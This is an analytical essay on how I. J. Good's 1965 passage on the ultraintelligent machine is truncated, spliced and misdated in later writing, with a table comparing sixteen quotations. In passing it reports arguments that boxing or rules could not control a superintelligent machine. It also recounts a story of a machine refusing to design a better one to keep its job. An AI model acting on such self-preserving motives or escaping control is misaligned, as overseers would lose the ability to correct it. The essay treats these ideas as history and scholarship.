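# How I. J. Good's 1965 Passage on the Ultraintelligent Machine Has Been Cut and Misdated

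## Good's paper and what the passage says

An intelligence explosion is the runaway improvement that would follow if machines more intelligent than people began designing even better machines. The phrase comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965) set out the argument for it in one paragraph of a long technical paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and writers on artificial intelligence have quoted that paragraph ever since. Many leave out the condition that ends its third sentence, and few mention the paper's opening sentence, which is about human survival. They also give different dates for the paper, ranging from 1963 to 1966.

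Good came to the subject from codebreaking. Born in London in 1916 as Isidore Jacob Gudak, according to MacTutor's *Irving John Good*, he took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. He worked his first shift there on the day the Royal Navy sank the Bismarck, according to The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good*. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) describes him as the main statistician in teams led by Alan Turing and, later, by the chess champion C. H. O'D. Alexander and the mathematician M. H. A. Newman. The work used early electronic computers and Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. He also worked on the Manchester Mark I, one of the first modern computers, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. He was a professor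 at Virginia Tech from 1967, and the university's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian inference.

The paper fills pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, and most of it concerns the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine (his term for a machine that far surpasses any person at everything intellectual) to be a very large artificial neural network. He thought engineers would need a better account of how real brains remember and understand before they could design one. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of a cell assembly, a great number of neurons that fire together for up to about half a second and suppress activity in the rest of the cortex while they do. One assembly might stand for a word or a familiar phrase. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups of neurons within an assembly.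 When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly fires next.

His best example is the recitation of pi. The mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer could both recite several hundred digits. They could not have worked out each digit from the one before it alone, since every digit recurs with different successors. The last six digits are enough, as long as no run of six repeats within the stretch they have learned. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. If subassemblies from the last six digits are still active, and have faded by different amounts, they determine the next digit. Good treats meaning in a similar way. He holds that a statement's meaning to a hearer is, physically, the set of subassemblies it leaves active, and that storing meanings takes far less space than storing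 wordings. If each proposition had a hundred possible phrasings, a brain that stored only the meaning would need a hundredth of the space for the propositions and a ten-thousandth for the links between pairs of them.

The chapter on subassemblies takes up twenty of the paper's fifty-eight pages. The explosion argument appears in the first paragraph of section 2, two short paragraphs of replies after it, and a sentence or two in the conclusions, which together come to a little over 300 words, or about one page. An abstract catalogued under Good (1966), which is the same paper with a later year attached, contains the definition of the machine and the point that it could design better ones, but the rest is about memory and meaning. It leaves out the explosion, human survival and control.

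Robert J. Bradbury put a transcription of the complete text on the web in 1999. It is not a facsimile, and Bradbury left queries in curly brackets where he doubted a spelling or an exponent. The only page numbers are in the paper's own table of contents, but they are enough to locate the sentences that matter, because each is at or near the start of a section. Two other copies allow some checking. Virginia Tech's library record for a three-page reprint of Good includes the opening sentence and the paragraph after it, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* includes the whole paragraph on the explosion, with its reference numbers. The copies differ only in their hyphens. In the opening sentence, Bradbury has "ultra-intelligent" and Virginia Tech has "ultraintelligent". A few sentences later, in the remark about who will design the later machines, Bradbury has "ultraintelligent" and Virginia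 Tech has "ultra-intelligent". The stray hyphens probably survive from line breaks in print. The blog post also has Bradbury's hyphen in the opening sentence, which suggests that the blogger copied Bradbury's text, so its agreement is weaker evidence than Virginia Tech's.

### The opening sentence and the introduction

The paper begins on page 31 with a one-sentence paragraph: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good offers no argument for this. He names no threat to man's survival and no date that would count as early, and he defines the machine only two pages later. In the next sentence he turns to engineering, saying that the designers will first have to learn more about how the brain works, how people think, or both.

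In that second paragraph, Good writes, "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", and declines to guess what principles those designers will use. He adds that man will probably build the "deus ex machina" in his own image. The phrase is a theatrical term for a god who arrives by stage machinery to rescue the plot. Good has just said that survival depends on a machine, so he almost certainly chose the phrase deliberately.

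The rest of the introduction is practical. Good expects the first machine to be very expensive, so economy matters. He thinks meaning serves economy, which gives the designer some use for semantics. The designer doesn't need a finished theory of it, because a well-built network will learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. Good doesn't apologize for speculating, since early work on any subject needs more speculation than later work. He outlines the later sections and warns that he has no blueprint. He thinks the machine will not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big" and others have built on a small scale. The introduction is about 750 words long, and Good does not return to survival after the opening sentence.

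### The passage

Section 2, "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", starts on page 33, and its first paragraph is the one people quote. The paragraph has five sentences and about 110 words. It is easiest to follow in six parts, two of which share the second sentence and two the third.

The passage begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A chess program that beats every human player does not meet this definition, and neither does a machine that merely equals the best human specialist in each field. But the machine only has to surpass any individual man, not a laboratory, a profession or mankind as a whole.

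Good next argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". He does not say what they would be better than. They might be better than the machines people design, or better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, and only the second reading leads toward an intelligence explosion.

Good writes after a semicolon that there "would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion, with human intelligence "left far behind". He puts the term "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks and cites three of his own earlier pieces: a 1951 book review, a 1959 research report for IBM and an essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he helped to edit. "Unquestionably" is a surprising word from a statistician who spent his career attaching probabilities to things, and nothing else in the paragraph is as strong.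 Good also shifts from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen.

The third sentence opens with the claim that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". The word "need" means that people could stop inventing without losing anything, because the machines would do it for them. Good does not predict that people will stop, or that they will lose the ability to invent.

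After a comma, Good adds the proviso that the claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition takes up sixteen of the sentence's thirty words, so a reader who skips it misses more than half the sentence. It also oddly relies on the machine itself to supply the method of control.

Good ends the passage with two sentences on science fiction. He finds it curious that the point is "made so seldom outside of science fiction", and adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Grammatically, "the point" could be the last-invention claim, the proviso attached to it, or the explosion. Two paragraphs later he complains that highly intelligent people can overlook the explosion, which slightly favors the third reading.

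In the next two paragraphs, which are seldom quoted, Good replies to two objections. He recalls a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answers that this would be no great obstacle, because even a selfish machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The other objection comes from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good accepts that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth building. But he thinks it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, though he has no calculation to support that figure.

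### The closing forecast

Section 9, the conclusions, begins on page 78. Good puts "conclusions" in quotation marks and explains that they are mainly his own opinions, as they would have to be on such a subject. His first is that it is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century", which did not happen.

On page 33, Good says that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. On page 78, he puts the odds of such a machine being built by the end of the twentieth century at only somewhat better than even. Applying "unquestionably" to that forecast makes him seem far more confident than he was.

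The forecast sentence also repeats the last-invention claim, but without the proviso. Good writes that the machine will be "the last invention that man need make" because it will lead to an intelligence explosion. Nothing in section 9 makes the claim depend on the machine's docility, a condition he had included forty-five pages earlier. He may have expected readers to carry the condition forward, as authors do when they summarize, or he may not have thought about it. The later sentence also drops the word "ever", which makes it possible to tell which of the two sentences a quotation comes from.

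### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, with one missing step filled in, the explosion argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at designing machines, and can design one better than itself.
4. The better machine is a better designer too, and can design one that is better again, and so on.
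5. So, once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, machine intelligence runs away and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good does not state step 4 in the passage. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits him with the basic argument and adds the repetition, writing that "each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn". Good comes closest to stating it in a remark on page 31, outside the famous paragraph, about who will design the later machines.

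Step 3 is less secure than it looks. The first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who built it, so it is reasonable to expect that it could improve on their work, and therefore on itself. But the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and a project on the scale Good had in mind (he talks of raising a hundred billion dollars) would employ a great many. A machine could be a far better designer than each of them and still not obviously better than all of them working together for years. Good doesn't discuss this, though he could reply that "far surpass" leaves plenty of room, and that one such machine could have the help of others.

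Step 5 has a larger gap, because a series of improvements can continue forever without amounting to much. Suppose each new machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as that predecessor improved on the one before. All the gains together would never add up to more than twice the first gain. An explosion requires gains that come quickly and don't shrink, or at least shrink slowly. Nothing in the definition or the design step guarantees either condition. Good writes "unquestionably" in the passage but gives no argument there about the size and speed of the gains. He also moves from "could" to "would", though a machine able to design its successor might not do it. His answer to the story of the selfish machine addresses part of that problem.

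The last-invention claim needs more than steps 1 to 5. If machines come to invent everything better than people can, people need not invent anything after the first such machine, provided that they benefit from what the machines invent. Good's proviso about docility limits only this claim, since steps 1 to 5 hold whether or not the machine is docile. The explosion argument also does not depend on the opening sentence or support it, because nothing in the five steps shows that people will perish without the machine.

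| Part of the text | Where it stands | Its place in the explosion argument |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | p. 31, first sentence of section 1 | None |
| Definition | p. 33, first sentence of section 2 | Step 1 |
| Design step | p. 33, second sentence | Steps 2 and 3 |
| Explosion | p. 33, same sentence | Step 5, the conclusion |
| Last-invention claim | p. 33, third sentence | Follows from the conclusion, with further assumptions |
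| Proviso | p. 33, end of the third sentence | None; it limits the last-invention claim |
| Science-fiction remark | p. 33, fourth and fifth sentences | None |
| Closing forecast | p. 78, near the start of section 9 | None; it adds a date |

So a writer who wants only the explosion argument can quote the first two sentences of the passage without losing any of Good's reasoning for it. If the quotation continues into the third sentence, stopping partway can lose part of what he says there.

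### Truncation, selective excerpt and splice

Leaving things out is not a fault in itself, since nobody can quote all fifty-eight pages, but it matters how far the missing words were from the quoted ones. Only a comma separates the last-invention claim from its proviso. The 750 words of the introduction and a section heading separate the opening sentence from the passage, and the closing forecast comes forty-five pages after the passage.

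A truncation is a quotation that ends before the author's sentence or paragraph does, with or without an ellipsis. Anyone who stops after "need ever make" has truncated Good in the middle of a sentence, where a cut is most likely to change what the sentence asserts. An ellipsis there shows that words are missing, but not that they state a condition. A quotation that stops after the proviso is also a truncation, because it omits the paragraph's last two sentences, on science fiction, but every sentence it quotes is complete.

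A selective excerpt quotes one part of a text in full and leaves out another part elsewhere in it. Someone who prints all five sentences of the passage and never mentions page 31 has made a selective excerpt. No ellipsis is due, because the quotation gives Good's exact words in order, with nothing missing between them. The fault, if there is one, lies in the choice of paragraph, and a reader can detect it only by going to the paper. A writer who quotes the whole forecast sentence from page 78 also makes a selective excerpt, and ends up with an unconditional last-invention claim without cutting anything.

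A splice joins sentences from separate places as if they followed one another. If Good's opening sentence is placed directly before his definition, the two read smoothly, as though he had declared that man's survival depends on an ultraintelligent machine and then immediately explained what one was. An ellipsis between them would show that text was omitted, but a reader would still assume that only a few words were missing, when the gap is most of two pages.

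## Where common quotations begin, stop and join

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat says that Good's passage deserves its place in so many books and papers, but that two of Good's ideas "almost always get left out". He means the opening sentence and the proviso.

This section compares sixteen quotations of Good's passage, dating from 1993 to 2026. Seven came from searches of research papers for his wording. Eight are included because they are well known or very recent, and the last comes from a web page that collects quotations, since people copy from pages like that. Because the set is small and hand-picked, it can show what writers do to the passage but not how often they do it.

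### Where they begin

Fifteen of the sixteen quotations begin with the passage's first words, "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined". A new section of Good's paper starts there, so a writer who begins at that point leaves out the paper's opening sentence without having to cut anything from the passage.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) is the exception. It begins quoting halfway through the second sentence, at "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and puts bracketed ellipses at both ends. This leaves out Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which a reader new to Good would need, and his point that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Only the conclusion of the argument remains. That is enough for Conitzer, who has already explained self-improving AI in his own words and quotes Good only to show that the idea is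 old.

Two of the fifteen also print the opening sentence, as a separate quotation before the passage. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on AI and legal reasoning, introduces that sentence by saying that Good wanted the machine built soon, "rather than emphasizing the dangers". It then quotes the passage as far as "the last invention that man need ever make", omitting the condition that follows, about keeping the machine under control. Those omitted words count most against the paper's description of Good.

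The other is the quotation page at organism.earth, where the opening sentence comes first in a list of eight extracts from Good's paper. Like Bradbury's transcription, it hyphenates "ultra-intelligent" in that sentence but not in the passage. The remaining extracts come from all over the paper, including its remarks on computer speed and on the physical storage of meaning, so whoever made the page was probably working from the complete text. Their version of the passage also stops at "make".

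### Where they stop

Two of the quotations include only the definition. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) places it in a short series of historical definitions, alongside ones from John McCarthy and Herbert Simon. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) turns it into a formal condition that a machine meets if it far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain. Neither paper needs the rest of the passage, and both quotations stop at the end of a sentence, so neither cuts the definition short.

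Both do change Good's term, however. The 2025 paper says that Good "defined superintelligence this way", and the 2024 paper puts "a superintelligent" in square brackets where Good has "an ultraintelligent". The brackets are honest about the substitution, but the two words don't always mean the same thing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Good's machine only has to outdo any one person. (The DeepMind report has no row in the table below. Where it discusses intelligence explosions, it cites Good in a list of nine works and doesn't quote him.)

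The next stopping point is the end of the second sentence, where Good says that human intelligence would be "left far behind". Conitzer and the philosopher Toby Ord both stop there. Ord's quotation, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), begins with the definition and ends with three dots. He then adds the step that Good left unstated, that each new machine can design the next, and the rest of his paper is about the mathematics of how fast such a process could grow. Stopping here keeps all of Good's reasoning for the explosion, and leaving out the last-invention claim avoids any risk of misstating it. Outside the sixteen, a book chapter by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy ends the quotation a few words earlier, at "intelligence explosion", which leaves out what Good says about human intelligence.

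Most of the quotations go on into the third sentence, and most of those stop at the comma in the middle of it. Nine of the sixteen end with the word "make":

- Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010)
- Barrat's main quotation
- Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*
- *Scientists in silico?* (2017)
- the paper on legal reasoning
- *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023)
- Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*
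- MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety
- the page at organism.earth

Only Barrat and *Scientists in silico?* put an ellipsis after "make" to show that the sentence continues. The other seven replace Good's comma with a period. Some style guides allow this when the shortened sentence is still grammatical, so it isn't necessarily careless. But "Thus the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" reads as a complete sentence, so readers have no sign that sixteen more words follow.

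That strong ending is probably why so many people stop there. The proviso that follows weakens it by adding a practical worry about control. *Data Science at the Singularity* quotes the shortened version and then praises Good as "a stylish writer" whose formulation is "charismatic and compelling". He was a stylish writer, but the quotation ends with a period he didn't put there, which makes it punchier than his full sentence.

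The list above suggests that people who drop the proviso may still be interested in controlling such machines. Aschenbrenner uses the passage as an epigraph to his chapter on the intelligence explosion, and a later part of the same essay calls reliable control of much smarter AI systems "an unsolved technical problem". MIRI's FAQ explains at length why locking a superintelligent machine in a box would probably fail, and why rules imposed by human designers would also fail. It argues that such rules pit human ingenuity against something cleverer. Good's proviso, which has the machine itself explain how to control it, bears directly on that problem, but the FAQ leaves it out. Skeptics drop the proviso too. Walsh's paper, which argues that a technological singularity may never be near, ends the quotation at the same word as Aschenbrenner.

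A writer who cut the proviso may still have read it. *Scientists in silico?* follows its quotation with Bowden's remark about the usual method of making human brains, which Good reports two paragraphs after the passage. The writer most likely found the remark there, after reading past the proviso.

Three quotations keep the proviso and stop right after it, at the end of Good's third sentence: those in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and the survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vinge then resumes quoting from another part of Good's paper. Bostrom and the 2025 survey quote only whole sentences, so they need no ellipses.

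None of the sixteen includes the two sentences on science fiction that end the passage. Even Barrat overlooks them when he restores the proviso, calling the sentence that contains it the last in the paragraph. He does quote a line from a later page that makes the same complaint, where Good says that his remarks on the social effects of such machines deserve emphasis "outside of science fiction".

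A few writers make smaller changes. Walsh and the paper on legal reasoning both drop Good's quotation marks around "intelligence explosion". The legal paper also hyphenates "ultraintelligent" every time and adds a comma after "Thus". These changes don't affect the argument, but they mean that a passage presented as a quotation may not be Good's exact text.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says that the process Good described would end in intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects", and cites those words as a direct quotation from page 33 of his paper. The passage begins on that page but doesn't contain them. Its closest wording is "left far behind". Perhaps someone put quotation marks around a paraphrase. The table omits this quotation because its words don't come from the passage.

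### Vinge's splice

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and it did much to spread the word "singularity" for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. He quotes Good's first three sentences accurately, including the proviso. He then inserts an ellipsis and quotes the closing forecast, as far as "the last invention that man need make".

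The dots stand for forty-five pages, but on Vinge's page the two extracts form a single paragraph, and it reads like one continuous thought.

Vinge also ends the forecast early, putting a period where Good's sentence continues "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". This is partly excusable, because his readers had met the intelligence explosion two sentences before. But the clause supports Good's second statement that the machine will be the last invention people need to make. Without it, the nearest apparent support is the proviso. The paragraph can then seem to say that the machine must be docile and that a docile one will probably exist by 2000, a forecast Good didn't make.

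The splice is better than the usual quotation in one respect, since it includes Good's cautious "more probable than not" as well as his confident "unquestionably".

Vinge evidently didn't believe Good's forecast. A little earlier in the essay, he writes that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he doesn't point out that Good's date is different. He is one of the few writers to quote Good's proviso in full, though he doubts that anyone could meet it. Immediately after the quotation, he says that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", and that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool". Later he argues that neither confining the machine nor building rules into it would work.

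The quotation page at organism.earth prints both extracts without splicing them. It gives the closing forecast as a separate item, with its reason and the next sentence, in which Good says that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way". But the page cuts the proviso from the passage, and none of its eight extracts includes it. The last-invention claim therefore appears twice without a condition, once because of this cut and once because Good wrote the sentence that way.

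### The count

In the table, "yes" means that the text prints Good's words for that part in full, either in the main quotation or in a separate one beside it. The two undated pages come last. MIRI's FAQ dates from 2011 or later, because it mentions IBM's Watson computer winning *Jeopardy!* that year.

| Year | Source | Opening sentence | Proviso | Science-fiction remark | Last words quoted from the passage | Cut marked? |
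|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | No | Yes | No | "under control" | Yes at the join, no at the end of the forecast |
| 2010 | Chalmers | No | No | No | "need ever make" | No |
| 2013 | Barrat | Restored afterwards | Restored afterwards | No | "need ever make" | Yes |
| 2014 | Bostrom | No | Yes | No | "under control" | No |
| 2016 | Walsh | No | No | No | "need ever make" | No |
| 2017 | *Scientists in silico?* | No | No | No | "need ever make" | Yes |
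| 2020 | *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* | Yes | No | No | "need ever make" | No |
| 2023 | *Data Science at the Singularity* | No | No | No | "need ever make" | No |
| 2024 | *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* | No | No | No | "however clever" | No |
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | No | No | No | "need ever make" | No |
| 2025 | *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* | No | No | No | "however clever" | No |
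| 2025 | *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | No | Yes | No | "under control" | No |
| 2026 | Ord | No | No | No | "left far behind" | Yes |
| 2026 | Conitzer | No | No | No | "left far behind" | Yes, at both ends |
| Undated | MIRI | No | No | No | "need ever make" | No |
| Undated | organism.earth | Yes | No | No | "need ever make" | No |

Barrat's own quotation shouldn't count in a test of his claim, because he restored both parts to make it. Thirteen of the other fifteen quotations lack the opening sentence, so "almost always" is a fair description.

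Barrat's "almost always" is too strong for the proviso. Twelve of the fifteen quotations lack it, but four of those stop before the last-invention claim, so they contain nothing for the proviso to qualify. Of the eleven that reach the claim, eight cut the proviso and three keep it. A few lines later, Barrat calls this half of the sentence "frequently omitted", which fits better.

The difference between the two results is small, and a few different choices could have erased or widened it. Adding flyingpenguin's post, which has both the opening sentence and the whole passage, would raise both counts by one. Searching for Good's wording is also more likely to find writers who quote him at length than those who use a phrase or two. Most of these texts appeared after Barrat's book, so they are little evidence of whether he was right in 2013. Only Vinge and Chalmers are definitely earlier, and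 one keeps the proviso while the other cuts it.

Quotations get copied, which is another reason not to treat the count as a rate. If ten people take the passage from one shortened version, the table gains ten rows, but only one person decided where to stop. The shared ending at "make" doesn't prove that this happened, since anyone might be tempted to stop at a comma before a condition. In one case outside the table, though, the page includes the source of its quotation.

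### How Barrat's shortened line reached a course page

Barrat shortened his main quotation on purpose. He first shows readers the passage as they usually see it, ending with an ellipsis after "make". A few paragraphs later, he tells them what is missing and prints the third sentence in full, with his own emphasis. This works well for someone who reads the whole excerpt, but it leaves a cut version for others to copy.

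A 2017 course page at Roanoke College lists quotations for students, and the first is the last-invention claim, from "Thus" to "make". The page credits it to Good's paper by way of *Our Final Invention*. The ellipsis has moved outside the closing quotation mark, where it looks more like a pause than a sign that Good's sentence continues. The page also omits the two sentences before the claim, leaving "Thus" without the reasoning it refers to.

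The next item on the list is the opening sentence, also credited to Good through Barrat. In the excerpt, Barrat restores that sentence and the proviso in the same short passage, so the compiler probably saw both and took only one. The page also correctly credits Barrat with two comments on the proviso, that keeping the machine under control "isn't a given" and that "the machine will have to tell us itself". Students can therefore read Barrat's explanation of the proviso without seeing the proviso itself, and they cannot tell that Good put it in the sentence at the top of the list.

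Further down, the course page credits Barrat with the remark that Good captured the essence of the runaway but didn't pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge made that remark in 1993, and it presumably reached the college through Barrat's book. Vinge had just quoted Good's condition in full. The course page includes the criticism in a list that omits the condition, which makes the criticism look more deserved than it was.

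## What is lost without the sentence on human survival

The Roanoke students did at least see the opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most people who encounter Good's work through a quotation never see it.

### What the sentence claims

Good writes that the "survival" of "man" depends on the machine, which is a stronger claim than saying that prosperity or scientific progress depends on it. "Man" presumably means the species, since he writes "the human race" when he returns to the subject, so in his view the alternative to building the machine is extinction.

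"Depends on" means that people need the machine to survive, not that the machine guarantees their survival. A patient whose survival depends on an operation can still die on the operating table. So Good doesn't contradict himself when he worries two pages later about keeping the machine under control.

The sentence on human survival is very pessimistic about how people would manage without an ultraintelligent machine, and it doesn't predict that building one will turn out well. It is still easy to mistake for optimism. Barrat says that he used to group Good with optimists like the futurist Ray Kurzweil, partly because the paper "hangs man's survival" on such a machine.

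The word "early" gives a reason to hurry. Good sets no deadline, but his other dates suggest a rough one. He expected that by about 1980 people working closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants, and he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the century. Unless he believed that people were probably doomed already, "early" has to mean within decades.

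### The support Good gives it

Good returns to survival in section 2, three paragraphs after the passage, where he tries to work out how much money an ultraintelligent machine would be worth.

Good starts from an estimate by C. F. Carter that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He writes that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might do enormous harm instead of enormous good. But since the machine will give people "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", he suggests a value of one megakeynes, which is a million times Carter's figure, or 10<sup>17</sup> pounds.

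Good uses a joke unit of money for a serious purpose. He doubts that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes (100 million pounds), and thinks even that would be hard to raise before the machine existed. He thinks the project is worth a very large sum because human survival is at stake, which may be why he put survival at the top of the paper.

This is a weaker claim than the opening sentence. How much the machine helps depends on people's chance of surviving with it compared with their chance without it. In section 2 Good gives only the first, which he calls "good". The opening sentence, taken strictly, implies that the second is zero, and nothing in section 2 supports that. The claim is also about surviving "indefinitely". People might last for thousands of years without an ultraintelligent machine and still not survive indefinitely, so the claim is not an argument for building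 one soon.

Good then turns to "the opposite possibility", that the human race will become redundant. He asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one. He expects the machines to create social problems, but says they "might" solve those as well as the ones "created by microbes and men". "Microbes" presumably refers to disease, while "men" could cover many problems, including war. This passage is the closest he comes to naming a danger, but he doesn't suggest that any of these problems would kill everyone.

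Good ends the paragraph by predicting that people will fear and respect such machines, "and perhaps even" love them. He adds that all these remarks seem to him "very real and urgent". He applies "urgent" to his worries about redundancy and pain as much as to his hopes, though the word seems to echo "early" in the sentence on survival.

The uncertain sign is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the opening sentence. If people are certain to die out without the machine, building it can't lower their chance of surviving. It could still do harm in other ways, such as by killing them sooner or making them miserable. Good may have had that in mind, but I think it more likely that he overstated his case in the opening sentence, and that the milder claim in section 2 is closer to what he believed.

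### Barrat's explanation

Barrat offers the reasons Good left out. According to Barrat, Good felt people were "beset by so many complex, looming problems" that only better thinking could save them, and that superintelligent machines would supply it. Barrat's examples are the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. He also points to Bletchley Park, where Good had seen computing machines help defeat a mortal threat.

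Good doesn't mention the arms race, pollution, war or Bletchley in the paper. His silence about Bletchley proves nothing, because the codebreakers had sworn to keep their work secret for thirty years. He does cite M. H. A. Newman, his old section head, but only for a 1946 remark that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper".

Barrat states the first part of his explanation as fact, then becomes more careful. He calls the connection with Bletchley "the link in my mind", and says that Good "might have been thinking" about the crises of the 1960s. Part of his evidence is a dinner with Good's friend Golde Holtzman, who told him that the Second World War, the Holocaust and the treatment of Turing stirred Good's feelings. Barrat also reports a more technical motive from a 1996 interview, in which Good said he wrote the paper after studying artificial neural networks. That explains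 why Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was possible, but not why he thought people would die out without one.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962), which Good cites in the passage itself, gives Barrat some support. In it, Good expected intelligent machines to make rapid progress in medicine and to offer useful political and economic suggestions. If the suggestions were sensible, and the machines came in boxes impressive enough to give them status, "we should at last have an effective deus ex machina". Good had therefore already applied that phrase to machines that advise governments when he used it again in the later paper, a few sentences after the one on survival. He also imagined the first two machines, one American and one Russian, meeting at a summit conference and deciding to join themselves into one, which he called "a possible route to world government".

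The Cold War was evidently on Good's mind, and a late note of his, which changes "survival" to "extinction", places the opening sentence in that period. But the essay only partly supports Barrat. The conflict Good feared there was between the machines, and he wanted a single machine under the United Nations to prevent it. He thought political advice from machines would be necessary because of problems the machines themselves would have caused, such as unemployment, and overpopulation once disease was gone.

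In 1962 Good also considered what would happen if machines never became intelligent enough for any of this. People might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" and look to specially bred human geniuses for explosive progress in science. He didn't suggest that humanity would die out. Either he had grown more worried by the time he wrote the paper, or this is another sign that its first sentence is stronger than his considered view.

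Barrat is probably right that Good was thinking of the dangers people create for themselves. The particular crises Barrat lists are less certain, partly because they have to fit the dates of Good's drafts. A writer who repeats the explanation should credit it to Barrat.

### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann has read the whole passage, from the definition to the remarks on science fiction, and Ben has read the same passage plus the paper's opening sentence. Neither knows anything else about Good, and both believe what he wrote.

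Ann can't tell from the passage whether anyone should build the machine. It describes what would happen if someone did, which gives her reasons on both sides, since people would no longer need to invent anything but would also be left far behind. If she thinks the machine has a one in ten chance of being docile and would otherwise wipe people out, she will oppose building it, because as far as she knows people will survive without it.

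Ben accepts the same odds but comes to the opposite conclusion, because he believes people won't survive without the machine and one chance in ten is better than none. He and Ann disagree only about what happens if nobody builds it.

Ben's conclusion holds only if "depends on" means that people cannot survive without the machine. Good may have meant only that their prospects are much worse without it. If Ben puts their chance of surviving without the machine at one in four, he should turn down a one-in-ten chance with it, just as Ann does. Good gives no figure for either chance.

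They also differ over timing. The passage gives Ann no reason to hurry, and the proviso gives her some reason to wait. If engineers spent an extra fifty years making sure the machine would be docile, she would see no loss. Ben would have to worry that people might not have fifty years. He still couldn't draw up a schedule, because Good doesn't say how long they have or how much safety is worth giving up for speed.

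Ann could read Good as either warning about the machine or urging people to build it, and she will probably be guided by the book in which she found him. In a book about the dangers of AI, a phrase like "keep it under control" reads as a warning. Ben can see that Good wanted the machine soon, so he will take the proviso as a condition on a project Good favored.

Ben is closer to the truth, but he could easily make Good sound too confident, because he hasn't seen Good's remarks about the uncertain sign or the human race becoming redundant. Good urged people to build the machine while admitting that it might turn out very badly.

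### When leaving it out is fair

Defenders of the shorter quotation usually call it ordinary excerpting. The opening sentence is in another section of the paper, the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need it, and Good barely argues for it. Someone who wants the explosion argument can reasonably start on page 33.

For many writers that defense is sound. Chalmers says that the "basic argument here was set out by" Good, and then examines the argument. Bostrom, in the extract from *Superintelligence* on the e-book site Bookmate, says that Good might have been the first to set out "the essential aspects of this scenario". Neither introduction is about what Good hoped or feared, so a reader who had seen page 31 would have no reason to change them.

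The defense fails when a writer uses the quotation to show Good's attitude. Vinge does this when he complains, after his quotation, that Good doesn't pursue the "most disturbing consequences" of the runaway. The complaint is partly fair, since Good gives the redundancy of the human race only half a sentence. But Vinge leaves out that half sentence, which comes between the two extracts he joined, and he also leaves out Good's view that humanity would go extinct if the machine wasn't built. These omissions make Good seem not to have thought about the stakes.

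An epigraph is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner, for instance, borrows Good's authority for a chapter by opening it with the passage, though he makes no claim about Good's attitude. A reader may well assume that Good would have agreed with the chapter.

Good's sentence has little argument behind it, but I don't think that makes it poor evidence of what anybody thought. He gave it a paragraph to itself at the start of a fifty-eight-page paper, and he quoted it when he looked back on the paper more than thirty years later. He may have exaggerated, but he clearly meant people to notice it.

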